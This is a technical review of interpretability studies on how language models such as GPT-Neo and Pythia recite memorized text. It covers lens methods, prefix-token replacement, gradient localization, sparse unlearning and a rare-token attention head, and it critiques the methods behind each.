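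Other evidence also suggests that later layers contribute to recitation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish types of memorized passages using a language model's attention patterns. Lower layers were the most useful for identifying passages the model could partly guess, for example by repeating something in the prefix. The last layer was the most useful for identifying passages the model had to recall, and the informative connections in that layer were to tokens a short distance back. A layer can help a classifier without being necessary for recitation, but the result is consistent with experiments in which removing late attention blocks reduced recitation.

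### Misreadings in the early layers

It is hard to tell at which layer a prediction forms, partly because the logit lens works poorly in the early layers. The lens in effect assumes that the remaining layers would add nothing. If those layers raise the logit of "the" by 5 in every text, the lens understates the odds of "the" by a factor of about 150, although the increase has nothing to do with the passage. To limit such errors, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers and treats the readings as evidence of what a vector contains, without inferring causes.

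Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the problem in several models. They note that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, the model family in the idiom experiments, but in GPT-Neo 2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top-ranked token was often the one the model had just read. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4–5 bits (KL divergence) at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

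Their alternative was the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's vector h before reading it:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The researchers ran the model on ordinary text and, without changing its weights, adjusted each layer's matrix A and vector b to bring the lens's predictions at that layer as close as possible to the model's final predictions. In the example above, b could add the missing 5 logits for "the", and A could convert features from the form used in early layers to the form used in the last layer.

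A lens trained to predict the final output might rely on information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens's output, erased them one at a time, and measured the effect on the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This makes the tuned lens more credible, although it still shows only what information is available at a layer and can't show when the model's choice of word becomes fixed.

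*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers gave the models Wikipedia text cut off at random points and recorded which token ranked first after each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked token after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, though these ten account for only about a third of the final predictions. The model later replaced about 80% of these early guesses. When a token outside the 1,000 most frequent ranked first after layer 1, the model replaced it almost every time. The researchers' explanation is that the early layers have gathered little information from the context, so a common word is their best guess.

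The ordinary logit lens showed the opposite, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. To check that the tuned lens hadn't created the preference for common words, the researchers trained a version in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on training. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers.

In the idiom study, Haviv and colleagues thought word frequency explained little of the low starting rank of memorized words, because the two were only weakly correlated. But they measured rank with the logit lens, which Gupta and colleagues found greatly underestimates the probability of frequent tokens in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B. If the lens does the same in GPT-2, we would expect a weak correlation even if frequency mattered. Idioms tend to end in nouns such as "lunch" and "milk", whereas random Wikipedia snippets often continue with "the"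 or "of", so the kind of word could explain part of the difference in starting rank.

In the tuned-lens results for both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at around layer 20. The layer also depended on a token's position in the answer. When Pythia 6.9B correctly answered a factual question with three tokens, as in "New York City", the first token reached the top at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. These averages come from different numbers of prompts, so they don't follow the same answers from start to finish.

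A recited paragraph contains many common words, and each token after the first has recited text before it. If recitation behaves like these examples, its tokens will reach first place at very different depths, and an average over the whole passage will not show this. Gupta and colleagues did not separate memorized from unmemorized text, so whether memorized tokens rise in rank differently from equally common and predictable ones remains untested with the tuned lens.

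### What "decided early" can mean

Claims that a model decides early on a memorized word can refer to three different things, which require different evidence.

The next word may already rank first after an early layer, but it can lose the lead later, so there must be a rule for which layer to count. If the top-ranked tokens after six successive layers are "the", "a", "lunch", "the", "lunch" and "lunch", then "lunch" first leads after layer 3, but the top prediction stops changing only at layer 5. Belrose and colleagues call the layer where it stops changing the prediction depth. In one of their examples, the tuned lens showed Pythia 12B becoming very confident at early layers on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which they took as a sign of some memorization. This suggests that the rise in probability needn't always come late, but a single famous passage is slight evidence, especially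 one in which "it was the" and "of times" recur and the model can partly copy from the prompt.

After some layer, the word may be **causally fixed**, meaning that the model will produce it whatever the rest of the prefix contains. Activation patching can test this. In the newsletter example, a researcher could copy the vector at "from" after layer 5 into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt. If the model still produced "TIME", the vector must already have contained everything the later layers needed from the newsletter.

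Gupta and colleagues did a similar experiment with two question formats. They took the vector at the answer position from a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it into a multiple-choice prompt. Pythia 6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D when they inserted the vector in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later ones. The tuned lens predicted the layer of this switch well in three of the four models, but its prediction for Llama 3 8B was too late. The experiment locates the layer where a model chooses between two sets of possible answers, which is a much coarser choice than one exact word. For idioms, switching off upper MLP blocks rarely changed the word, but the attention heads in those layers could still bring in information from the prompt.

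An early layer may contain information that later layers need, without yet favouring the correct next word. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell memorized from non-memorized tokens in Pythia 1B. The probes were very accurate by layer 3 and reached 99.9% at best. To label tokens for the probes, Slonski found a neuron in layer 10 that separated 100 memorized texts from similar non-memorized ones, and used its activity to label two million tokens. The accuracy figures are probably inflated, because he kept only runs of at least ten tokens that the neuron classified consistently, and tested the probes on tokens labelled in the same way. The probes show that layer 3 already contains most of the information that determines the neuron's response. That information could be as general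 as the text being a familiar speech or licence, which would not be enough to choose the next word.

Research on factual recall gives some reason to distinguish a model's preparation for recall from its choice of a word. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used the logit lens to compare a model's memorized answer with a different answer supplied in the prompt. In every model family tested, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Reciting a passage is a different task from recalling a fact, but early layers could signal that a passage is familiar even if the model chooses the next word equally late.

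## Memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo: influential prefix tokens and lower-layer gradients

Stoehr and colleagues studied how GPT-Neo 125M recites memorized paragraphs. They changed prefixes one token at a time to find which tokens a recitation depends on, and they used gradients to find which weights it is most sensitive to. They then adjusted a small share of those weights to see whether the model would stop reciting. Some tokens and weights mattered far more than others, but the experiments are weaker evidence about which weights store the text.

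### The two groups of paragraphs

The experiments compare the 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo recites in full with the 12,422 that scored 10 or less. Both groups come from a set of 13,450 passages that Stoehr and colleagues had filtered for variety. They removed passages with words that were disproportionately common in their source, such as "TripAdvisor", "license" and "copyright", and passages in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, which were mostly white space. They also looked at sorting the passages by loss instead of exact match, but this would have selected more code, which is generally easier to predict.

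Boilerplate was still common. Of the five memorized paragraphs the researchers print as representative, two are newsletter sign-up boxes, two are fragments of web-page code and one is a baseball trademark notice. The most frequent of the 13,450 passages occurs 40,382 times in the Pile. The two groups therefore probably differ in genre as well as memorization, and either could explain a difference in results between them. Most of the experiments use a sample of 50 paragraphs from each group.

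### Replacing one token of the prefix

For each of the 50 positions in a prefix, Stoehr and colleagues replaced the token there with a random one from the vocabulary and left the other 49 alone. The model then generated 50 tokens by greedy decoding, and the researchers compared them with its original output:

fall in EM = 50 − (number of tokens that agree before the first mismatch)

The test compares the model's output before and after a change, so it measures how easily the change alters the model's original continuation. For a memorized paragraph, that continuation is the training text. The training text can't be the baseline for non-memorized paragraphs because the model's output hardly matched it even before the change.

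In the newsletter example, replacing "email" in "Please enter a valid email address" lowered the exact match by 45, although about 20 tokens separate that word from the output. Other memorized paragraphs often had a few distinctive tokens with a large effect too, some of them early in the prefix.

A fall of 45 leaves five correct tokens, which cover "TIME. You can" and probably the start of "unsubscribe". The model still produced the publisher's name, the word hardest to guess from general knowledge of English, and then diverged from the training text in the middle of a stock sentence. So the model could retrieve "TIME" without "email", but "email" affected whether it kept to the exact wording afterwards.

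Stoehr and colleagues also print one altered continuation for each of their five examples. The newsletter's begins with a piece of a web address, then continues, "The D.C. Brief is a weekly newsletter focused on the latest news". It differs from the original from the first token, so it must come from a different replacement than the one that left five tokens intact. The researchers consider such continuations paraphrases, mostly valid in grammar and meaning. That description fits the newsletter better than the trademark notice, whose altered version mentions "provisions of the Koehlers" and ends with "Yamaha".

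The second sign-up box, from *The Nation*, shows a problem with the exact-match measure. Its memorized continuation starts "three actions in your inbox every week", and the altered one starts "03 in your inbox every week". The rest is identical. The exact match is 0 because the first token is wrong, even though the model recited nearly everything else. It could also have copied part of the first sentence, which already appears in the prefix. A large drop in exact match can therefore mean either that the model no longer recites the passage or that it made one small error. A score that tolerates a few edits, like the near-verbatim measures now common in extraction research, would distinguish these cases.

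Random replacement also both removes a word and inserts an unrelated one. If "email" becomes "tractor", the recitation might fail because it depended on "email" or because "tractor" made a sign-up form less likely. Trying several replacements at each position, including close synonyms, would help separate these two causes.

### Why memorized paragraphs are harder to disturb

Across 50 paragraphs of each kind, replacing a token had more effect on average the closer it was to the output. This is expected for any text, since nearby words usually constrain the next word most. More surprisingly, memorized paragraphs were, on average, harder to disturb than non-memorized ones. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that memorized text is more firmly "baked" into the model, while other text can easily change to a continuation that is about as likely.

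Confidence alone could produce this difference. Suppose that after a replacement, each token of the continuation has a fixed chance s of staying the same as long as all the earlier ones did. The expected exact match is then

s + s² + … + s⁵⁰.

This comes to 39 if s is 0.99 and to 17.5 if s is 0.95, so the average drops are 11 and 32.5. A four-point difference in the stability of single tokens almost triples the drop. Memorized tokens usually lead the alternatives by a larger margin, so the same disturbance changes them less often. To show that recall is robust in some further way, the researchers would have needed to test non-memorized paragraphs that the model continues with equal confidence.

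The noise experiment in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* seems to suggest the opposite, because the attention heads' outputs recovered less from noise when the text was memorized. But that experiment compared internal vectors, which can change considerably without changing which token ranks first. The noise also affected every position, whereas replacing one token leaves 49 others from which the model can still identify the passage.

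The same paper provides separate evidence that prefixes contain more information than recall requires. It measured the smallest number of prefix tokens that still produced the whole memorized continuation. For Pythia and StarCoder models, this was often half of the 32-token prefix or less. If 16 tokens are enough, replacing one of the 32 will often have no effect on the output.

The text before a passage also seems to matter more than the text after it, even for models that can use both. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) tested models trained to fill in a missing middle section. Replacing the true preceding text with a distractor almost eliminated recall of repeated book excerpts, while replacing the true following text had a smaller effect.

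### The start of the context window

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect of early tokens, but "early" there means near the start of the context window, the longest stretch of text that a model can read at once. The researchers trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the data came from Project Gutenberg books, including sets of 500 excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and filled the window exactly, so a given sentence was in the same position every time.

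The researchers gave the models a 500-token prefix from an excerpt and scored the next 500 tokens by Rouge-L, the longest sequence of words that the output and the true text share in the same order, as a fraction of the true text's length. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. For excerpts seen 128 times, the smallest model scored 0.744 and the largest 0.965 when the prefix came from the very beginning. Scores dropped sharply when the prefix started further into the excerpt, and longer prefixes recovered only part of the drop. Given just the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts.

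Xu and colleagues conclude that the models use the first tokens of the window as anchors for retrieval. To check whether the anchor was the special marker that opens each document, they retrained the smallest model so that it couldn't attend to the marker. Recall from the beginning of an excerpt barely changed, which suggests that the opening words are enough of a cue.

In another experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with randomly chosen text from other books, so the repeated part always began in the middle of the window, after unrelated text. Even after 128 repetitions, Rouge-L for this part was 0.181 in both the smallest and the largest model, no better than for unrelated passages. The largest model had still learned a good deal about the text. Its typical probability for the correct token was about 28%, not far below the 34% for the newsletter that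 GPT-Neo recites in full.

These results don't explain the influence of "email" in GPT-Neo. Many websites carry the same sign-up box, so its copies probably fell at many different positions in the training windows, while the book excerpts always started at the beginning of a window. The tests with later prefixes both removed the opening words and moved text that the model had only seen later in a window to the start of the input. Either change might have caused the fall in recall.

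If recall of ordinary web text depended as heavily on position, placing a document before the prefix should disrupt recall. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* with 50,000 web passages from the Pile and three models of 7–8 billion weights. They put a related or unrelated document before each prefix and measured the probability of the next 32 tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if the typical probability was above about 61% per token. The newsletter in GPT-Neo would not meet that threshold.

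Passages far above this threshold almost always stayed above it with either document, and nearly all the changes were in borderline cases. Adding a document made more passages unextractable than extractable, but the effect weakened as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens. So a model can recall strongly memorized web text even when it isn't at the start of the input. The extreme dependence that Xu and colleagues observed may be partly due to excerpts that occupied the same positions every time.

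*Apertus* (2025), a technical report on a pair of open models, offers some indirect support for the idea of anchors. It found no verbatim recall of text repeated up to 128 times, with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. The models were trained with the Goldfish loss, which consistently leaves certain tokens out of the loss, and the report suggests that this stops the first tokens from becoming anchors. A simpler explanation is that the models never learn to predict the omitted tokens, so any long recitation is likely to break at one of them.

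### Where the gradients are largest

To find the weights involved in recitation, Stoehr and colleagues scored each of GPT-Neo's 600 weight matrices by its largest absolute gradient. They averaged the scores over 50 memorized paragraphs and, separately, over 50 non-memorized ones.

The gradients were larger overall for the non-memorized paragraphs, as expected for text that the model predicts less confidently. The groups also differed in how the gradients were distributed. For memorized paragraphs, relatively more of the total came from the lower layers, in both the attention heads and the MLP blocks, and for non-memorized paragraphs, more came from the higher ones. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this:

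| | Lower layers | Higher layers | Share in lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Non-memorized | 4 | 8 | 33% |

In this example, the memorized text has smaller gradients in both halves of the network, but most of its total gradient is in the lower half. The distinction between size and share matters because the paper's wording varies. Its abstract describes the gradients of memorized paragraphs as larger in the lower layers, while one figure caption describes them as lower there. The main text, the conclusion and a later figure support interpreting the claim as one about shares.

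The later figure divides the paragraphs by exact match into four groups: 0–10, 11–29, 30–49 and 50. The pattern shifts smoothly from one group to the next, so fully memorized paragraphs are the end of a continuum. But the model also becomes more confident as exact match rises, and we would see the same smooth shift if gradients moved towards the lower layers for any predictable text. Stoehr and colleagues didn't test unmemorized text that was equally predictable.

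In Pythia models, Eichin and colleagues confirmed that memorized passages are most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, but they did not find smaller gradients overall. Memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data had the highest overall sensitivity of any group, including the unmemorized controls. Eichin and colleagues excluded code, combined the gradients of all weights, and included the prefix in the loss, whereas Stoehr and colleagues took only the largest gradient in each matrix and computed the loss only on the continuation. The concentration of gradients in the lower layers is therefore better supported than the smaller overall gradients.

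### Unlearning with a thousandth of the weights

Stoehr and colleagues next asked whether changing the high-gradient weights would make the model forget. They needed an objective that would penalize recitation without damaging the model's other output, and adapted one from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). That study, on image classifiers, had found memorization spread over many layers but concentrated in a small number of neurons. The version for GPT-Neo is

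C = −L(memorized paragraph) + KL(current predictions, original predictions).

Training lowers C. The first term is the negative of the loss on a memorized paragraph, so lowering it raises the loss and makes the recited tokens less probable. The second term is the KL divergence between the changed and original models' predictions on a batch of non-memorized paragraphs. It is 0 when the model is unchanged and grows as the predictions drift from the original model's.

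Suppose the loss on the memorized paragraph starts at 0.4, so that C is −0.4. An update that raises the loss to 3.4 with a divergence of 0.5 brings C down to −2.9, which is an improvement. If the divergence were 3.5 instead, C would be 0.1, worse than at the start, because the damage to other text would outweigh the forgetting.

The researchers first used the gradients of C as scores and found a pattern similar to the earlier one. The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out most in both. A KL divergence has its minimum where the two sets of predictions are equal, so its gradient is zero in the unchanged model. The gradient of C at that point is therefore the gradient of the loss on the memorized paragraph with the sign reversed, and the non-memorized paragraphs can't affect the scores until the weights start to change. This means the two sets of scores are not independent evidence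 for the same components.

For the unlearning test, Stoehr and colleagues froze all but the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients and took 10 training steps. They excluded embeddings and bias terms, so they trained roughly 85,000 of the 85 million weights in the attention heads and MLP blocks. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on all 85 million weights and on a random 0.1% of them.

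Updating the high-gradient weights reduced the exact match on memorized paragraphs at least as much as updating all the weights, and it changed the model's continuations of non-memorized paragraphs less. Updating randomly selected weights didn't achieve the intended forgetting. The high-gradient weights could come from any layer, so Eichin and colleagues are wrong to describe this experiment as fine-tuning a single attention head.

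The researchers also tried to overwrite each memorized continuation with an altered one, such as the newsletter description quoted above. Here the objective lowers the loss on the altered continuation and keeps the same KL term. Updating only the high-gradient 0.1% of weights again worked about as well as updating all of them. Editing was harder than unlearning, partly because a single wrong token at the start can bring the exact match score down to 0, while a successful edit has to get a whole new passage right.

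### Whether the editable weights hold the text

The failure of the random selection is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the updates so that in the first step every selected weight moves by about the same amount η, however large its gradient. The loss on the memorized paragraph then rises by approximately

η × (sum of |∂L/∂w| over the selected weights).

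High-gradient weights are by definition the ones where a small step changes the loss most, so changing them would have more effect than changing random weights, wherever the model had stored the text. If the gradients of the selected weights are on average 20 times those of random weights, the same step will have 20 times the effect. Giving the random weights larger steps, or selecting weights with high gradients on other text, would be a stronger control. The sparse update may also have done less damage than the full one simply because it changed a thousandth as many weights.

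Even a well-controlled edit wouldn't show that the edited weights contain the passage. Suppose one head carries "The D.C. Brief" to the last position and a later MLP block turns it into "TIME". Changing the head's value matrix would stop the model from producing "TIME", but the association between the newsletter and its publisher would still be in the MLP block. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues more generally that a successful edit doesn't establish that a component was necessary or the best place to edit. Stoehr and colleagues designed their sparse update with this work in mind. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later tested the assumption that finding and changing particular weights removes knowledge effectively, and concluded that it doesn't hold.

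Nobody knows where GPT-Neo stores the newsletter, so the method can't be checked against a known answer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got around this problem by deciding in advance where a model would store its facts. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset, divided them into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Whenever the training text was about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. They did this with models of 1 and 7 billion weights, then applied several unlearning methods and recorded which weights each method altered.

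For email addresses in the smaller model, the strongest standard method, SimNPO, removed the details from the output nearly as well as an oracle given the right weights, but its changes were barely concentrated in those weights. The researchers measured precision as the probability that a weight from the assigned set would get a higher score for change than a weight from outside it. Chance is 0.5, and SimNPO reached 0.515 while the oracle reached 0.915. So a model can stop producing information after changes that mostly miss the weights where training put it.

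Where the weights were changed also made some difference to how permanent the forgetting was. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on other personal details and questioned them again, the oracle's model leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone and driver's-license numbers. Short facts in artificially assigned weights may behave differently from paragraphs learned in ordinary training, but the experiment shows that successfully unlearning something by changing certain weights doesn't prove it was stored there. The GPT-Neo test didn't include a fine-tuning attack, and Huang and colleagues later used reworded prompts to recover supposedly unlearned passages from other models.

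In the Pythia study, the parts of the model most aligned with learning the memorized passages also differed from the parts where removing weights stopped recitation. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights of Pythia 1B by how much each had helped lower the loss on 64 memorized passages during training. Setting the top 0.002% to zero, excluding embeddings, ended exact recitation of all 64 and raised the loss on control text only modestly. Most of the removed weights were in attention layers, although the MLP blocks had shown the strongest alignment with learning the passages.

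This may be because the ranking adds up each weight's contribution over all 64 passages, which favours weights that many passages share over weights specific to one. Shared attention weights could be part of a general mechanism for recalling text, with the words themselves spread across MLP weights that differ from passage to passage. Removing the same weights and testing the model on passages that weren't used to choose them could help check this. If the model could no longer recite those passages either, the weights would be more likely to belong to a shared mechanism than to hold the text of the original 64.

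## The attention head in GPT-Neo that attends to rare tokens

The weights that stood out most in GPT-Neo's gradients belong to a single attention head, which Stoehr and colleagues call the "memorization head." They found that it attends mainly to the rarest words in a prefix, and they suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by these words and then look up how it continues. The head's preference for rare words is well documented, but it appears on text in general, not only on memorized paragraphs. The paper reports no test of switching off this head alone.

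### How the head stands out

The paper calls it head 2 in layer 1, counting both from zero, so it is the third of 12 heads in the second of 12 layers. Only one layer comes before it, so the vectors it reads probably still represent little more than individual words.

The gradients of the head's value matrix can't show which tokens matter, because the same matrix processes every token. The researchers therefore also calculated the largest absolute gradient for the activations, which are the vectors the model computes at each position.

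In the newsletter example, the value vectors of head 2 scored high at "Subscribe" and "Washington" but not at neighbouring tokens such as "of" and the full stop, where most other heads in the layer scored higher. From the first generated token, head 2 also attended to words such as "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 attended more to punctuation and common function words. The researchers also plotted attention in layer 2 for another paragraph and report that the patterns in other layers look entirely different.

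The agreement between the gradients and the attention is partly built in. At position t, the head adds this vector to the residual stream:

output at t = W_O × (sum over j of aₜⱼvⱼ),

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j, aₜⱼ is the attention weight on it and W_O is the output matrix. The gradient for that value vector is therefore

∂L/∂vⱼ = sum over t of aₜⱼ W_Oᵀgₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at t. If a position gives "Washington" a weight of 0.30 and "of" a weight of 0.01, it contributes 30 times as much to the gradient at "Washington", whether or not the model has memorized the text. The gradient of the value matrix in turn comes from these same value-vector gradients. The measurements aren't identical, since the attention plot covers one position and the gradients combine many, but they provide less independent support for the head than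 their number suggests.

The token-replacement experiment is more independent because it intervenes on the input. Replacing "email" had a large effect, and "email" is one of the words that head 2 attends to. But the published attention plot covers only the first generated token, which is either "TIME" or the full stop after it, and the model got both right without "email". The head may still attend to "email" a few tokens later, when the recitation fails. A better test of the connection would be to correlate the attention on each token with the fall in exact match after its replacement, over many paragraphs.

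### The correlation with token frequency

To check whether the head prefers rare tokens beyond a few examples, Stoehr and colleagues made the following calculation:

1. Count how often each token occurs in the corpus, which contains 34,562 distinct tokens.
2. Rank the 50 tokens of each prefix from 0 (rarest) to 49 (most frequent), allowing ties.
3. Run the model on each paragraph and record how much attention each head gives to every prefix token from the first generated token.
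4. Add up each head's attention at each rank over all the paragraphs, and correlate the totals with frequency.

For head 2 in layer 1, the correlation between attention and token frequency was −0.97, the strongest association with rare tokens of any head compared. A correlation of −1 would mean that attention falls in a perfectly straight line as frequency rises.

With invented numbers and prefixes of only five tokens, the calculation looks like this:

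| Frequency rank | Token in prefix A | Attention in A | Attention in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Subscribe" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | "Washington" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 | "email" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | "of" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | "the" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average rank is 2 and the average attention is 0.20. Multiplying each rank's distance from 2 by the distance of its average attention from 0.20, and adding up the products, gives −0.90. The squared distances add up to 10 for the ranks and 0.085 for the attention, so the correlation is

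−0.90 / √(10 × 0.085) = −0.98.

Using totals instead of averages gives the same result. The correlation is weaker within each prefix, at −0.73 for prefix A and −0.54 for prefix B. In A, the head gives almost no attention to the second-rarest token, and in B it attends more to that token than to the rarest one. Adding the prefixes together smooths out these irregularities. The published −0.97 likewise describes an average trend over thousands of paragraphs, and the head could be much less consistent within any one of them.

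Ties may also strengthen the trend slightly. Common words often occur several times in a prefix and share a rank, which leaves other ranks empty. If most of the empty ranks are at the frequent end, the totals there will be low for every head. The comparison between heads is therefore more informative than the exact figure. The ranks are also relative to the other tokens in the same prefix, so "email" can rank as rare next to "to" and "of" even though it isn't rare on the web.

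### A signature made of rare words

Stoehr and colleagues offer a hypothesis about what this attention is for. The model may compute a signature of each paragraph, a "bag of its rare words", and use it as a query to look up the paragraph in its memory. "Bag" is a standard term for a collection of words that ignores their order. An attention head is well suited to producing one because its output is a weighted sum, such as

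0.30 v("Washington") + 0.25 v("Subscribe") + 0.20 v("email") + …,

and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. (Some information about order may survive, because each token's vector also encodes its position.) "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" each appear on a great many web pages, but far fewer pages contain all three close together. A later part of the network could respond to the combination and raise the probability of "TIME".

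The experiments support only the beginning of this account:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The head attends to the rarest tokens in the prefix | Observed, on average over many paragraphs |
| It brings information from them to the current position | Follows from how attention works, but the researchers didn't analyse what the information is |
| The result is different enough to identify the paragraph | Conjecture |
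| A later component uses it to retrieve the paragraph | Conjecture |
| The model finds the right place in the paragraph and produces the next token | Not covered by the hypothesis |

The rare words of the prefix can't determine each next token on their own, because they stay the same throughout the recitation while the correct next token changes 50 times. The model could use them as a signature to identify the newsletter, but it would also have to use the most recent tokens to determine whether "You" or "unsubscribe" comes next. Huang and colleagues found that models memorize shuffled text less well, so word order evidently matters for memorization too.

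The token-replacement experiment also indirectly tests the hypothesis. Its replacements came at random from the whole vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, about three in ten of which never occur in the corpus used for the frequency counts. Most replacements were therefore rare tokens, which head 2 should attend to strongly. Replacing "of" with such a token would leave all the original rare words in place but add a new one to the signature. If recall required a close match, changing almost any position should disrupt it, yet in many memorized paragraphs only a few distinctive tokens had a large effect when replaced. For the hypothesis to hold, the lookup would have to tolerate an extra rare word better than the loss of an important one. That is possible, but the hypothesis doesn't include a standard for how close the match must be.

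Two more direct tests are easy to design, but Stoehr and colleagues report neither. The first would replace only the common words of a prefix with other common words. The signature should survive this change even though the sentences no longer make sense. The second would use activation patching to insert head 2's output from the newsletter into a run on a different sign-up form. If the probability of "TIME" rose, the output would have to contain something specific to the newsletter.

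### A general habit of the head

The correlation can't show that the head has a special role in recitation, because the researchers computed it over every paragraph in their corpus. GPT-Neo recites only 3.3% of the paragraphs in the study's filtered set, so if the researchers used that set, the correlation mostly describes how the head behaves on text that the model doesn't recite.

This is compatible with the signature hypothesis. The model can't determine in advance whether it has memorized a paragraph, so it might compute a signature for all text and find a match only for some. But attending to rare tokens would be useful even without any lookup. A word that makes up one in 20 tokens carries log₂ 20, or about 4 bits of information, while one that makes up one in 10,000 carries about 13. "Washington" is better evidence of what a text is about than "of", even if the model has never seen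 the text before.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found a similar head in models trained for translation, a task that doesn't require recitation. The models translated English into Russian, German and French. The researchers examined the encoder, which reads the English sentence, and estimated how much each of its 48 heads contributed to the predicted word. In every model, one head in the first layer contributed far more than the others in that layer, and it attended to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

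In the model trained on film subtitles, among sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most common, this head gave the most attention to the rarest token in 66% and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In models trained on more formal text, it gave the most attention to one of the two rarest in more than half of such sentences. These percentages are counts of individual sentences, while the GPT-Neo result is a correlation. When Voita and colleagues removed the roughly two-thirds of the encoder's heads that the model needed least, a head for rare words was among the 17 that remained. An encoder can read the whole sentence at once and GPT-Neo can't, so the two heads may not have the same function. Still, a rare-word head near the input can evidently be useful for ordinary language processing.

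Switching off the head in GPT-Neo would help separate these explanations. A researcher could switch off each of the model's 144 heads in turn and record how many of the 442 paragraphs the model still recites and how much the loss on ordinary text rises. If switching off head 2 in layer 1 ended far more recitations than switching off other heads that are equally important for ordinary text, that head would have some special role in recall. The unlearning experiment can't replace this test because it wasn't limited to this head's weights.

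### What the patching experiments found

The paper's appendix describes two further experiments on 50 memorized paragraphs. For each paragraph, the researchers found the prefix token whose replacement changed the output most, which they call the perturbed token. The impact token is the first output token that changed. When "email" is the perturbed token in the newsletter, the impact token is the sixth token of the continuation.

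They first compared activation gradients at these two tokens in both the original and the altered paragraph. The largest gradients were in the keys and queries of layer 2, one layer above the memorization head, so the output was sensitive to what that layer's heads attended to. Head 2 in layer 1 might supply information that guides those heads, but the experiment doesn't test this.

They then patched activations at the perturbed token in both directions between the original and altered paragraphs, and measured the change in the negative log-likelihood of the impact token. They say in their discussion of related work that patching points to different components than the gradients do, but in their limitations section they say that the various methods point to similar components and mechanisms.

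How much this counts against the memorization head depends on which activations were swapped. Suppose the head carries information from "email" to the end of the prefix. Its output at "email" contains what it has gathered from earlier words, so patching that output would have little effect even if the head were essential to the recitation. Later positions receive the head's value vector at "email" through the head. If replacing that vector had no effect, it would be evidence against the head's importance, although another head might supply the same information.

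### Later evidence in GPT-Neo and Pythia

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the rare-token correlation analysis in GPT-Neo or any other language model. Some later papers nevertheless describe the head's role as established. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, write that it plays a crucial role in memorization. They studied the same GPT-Neo model and identified small sets of connections that influence whether it recites, but they don't report whether those sets include this head. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how models process rare tokens, switched off attention heads one at a time, but only in layers 20–30, so it didn't test heads near the input.

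The closest parallel is a head in Pythia 1B that Eichin and colleagues found by zeroing the heads of three attention layers one at a time. Without it, the model could recite only six of 64 passages. Five of those six were among the 32 that occur more than five times in the training data, and one was among the 32 rarer ones, so the head matters for both kinds. Eichin and colleagues also found that training on one frequently repeated passage tended to help the model with others, and that for roughly the first 20,000 training steps this effect came largely from attention heads in the lower layers. This is some evidence that many passages share a mechanism.

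This isn't a replication of the GPT-Neo result, however. The Pythia head is the first head of the first layer, and Eichin and colleagues did not examine which tokens it attends to, so it may have nothing to do with rare words. The search found no such head in the larger Pythia models, where the strongest alignment between passages moved to higher attention layers. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, likewise see no narrow set of critical heads in GPT-2 XL or in Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, because removing different sets of heads reduced recitation in each model.

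## Sequences planted in Pythia's training data: what triggers their recall

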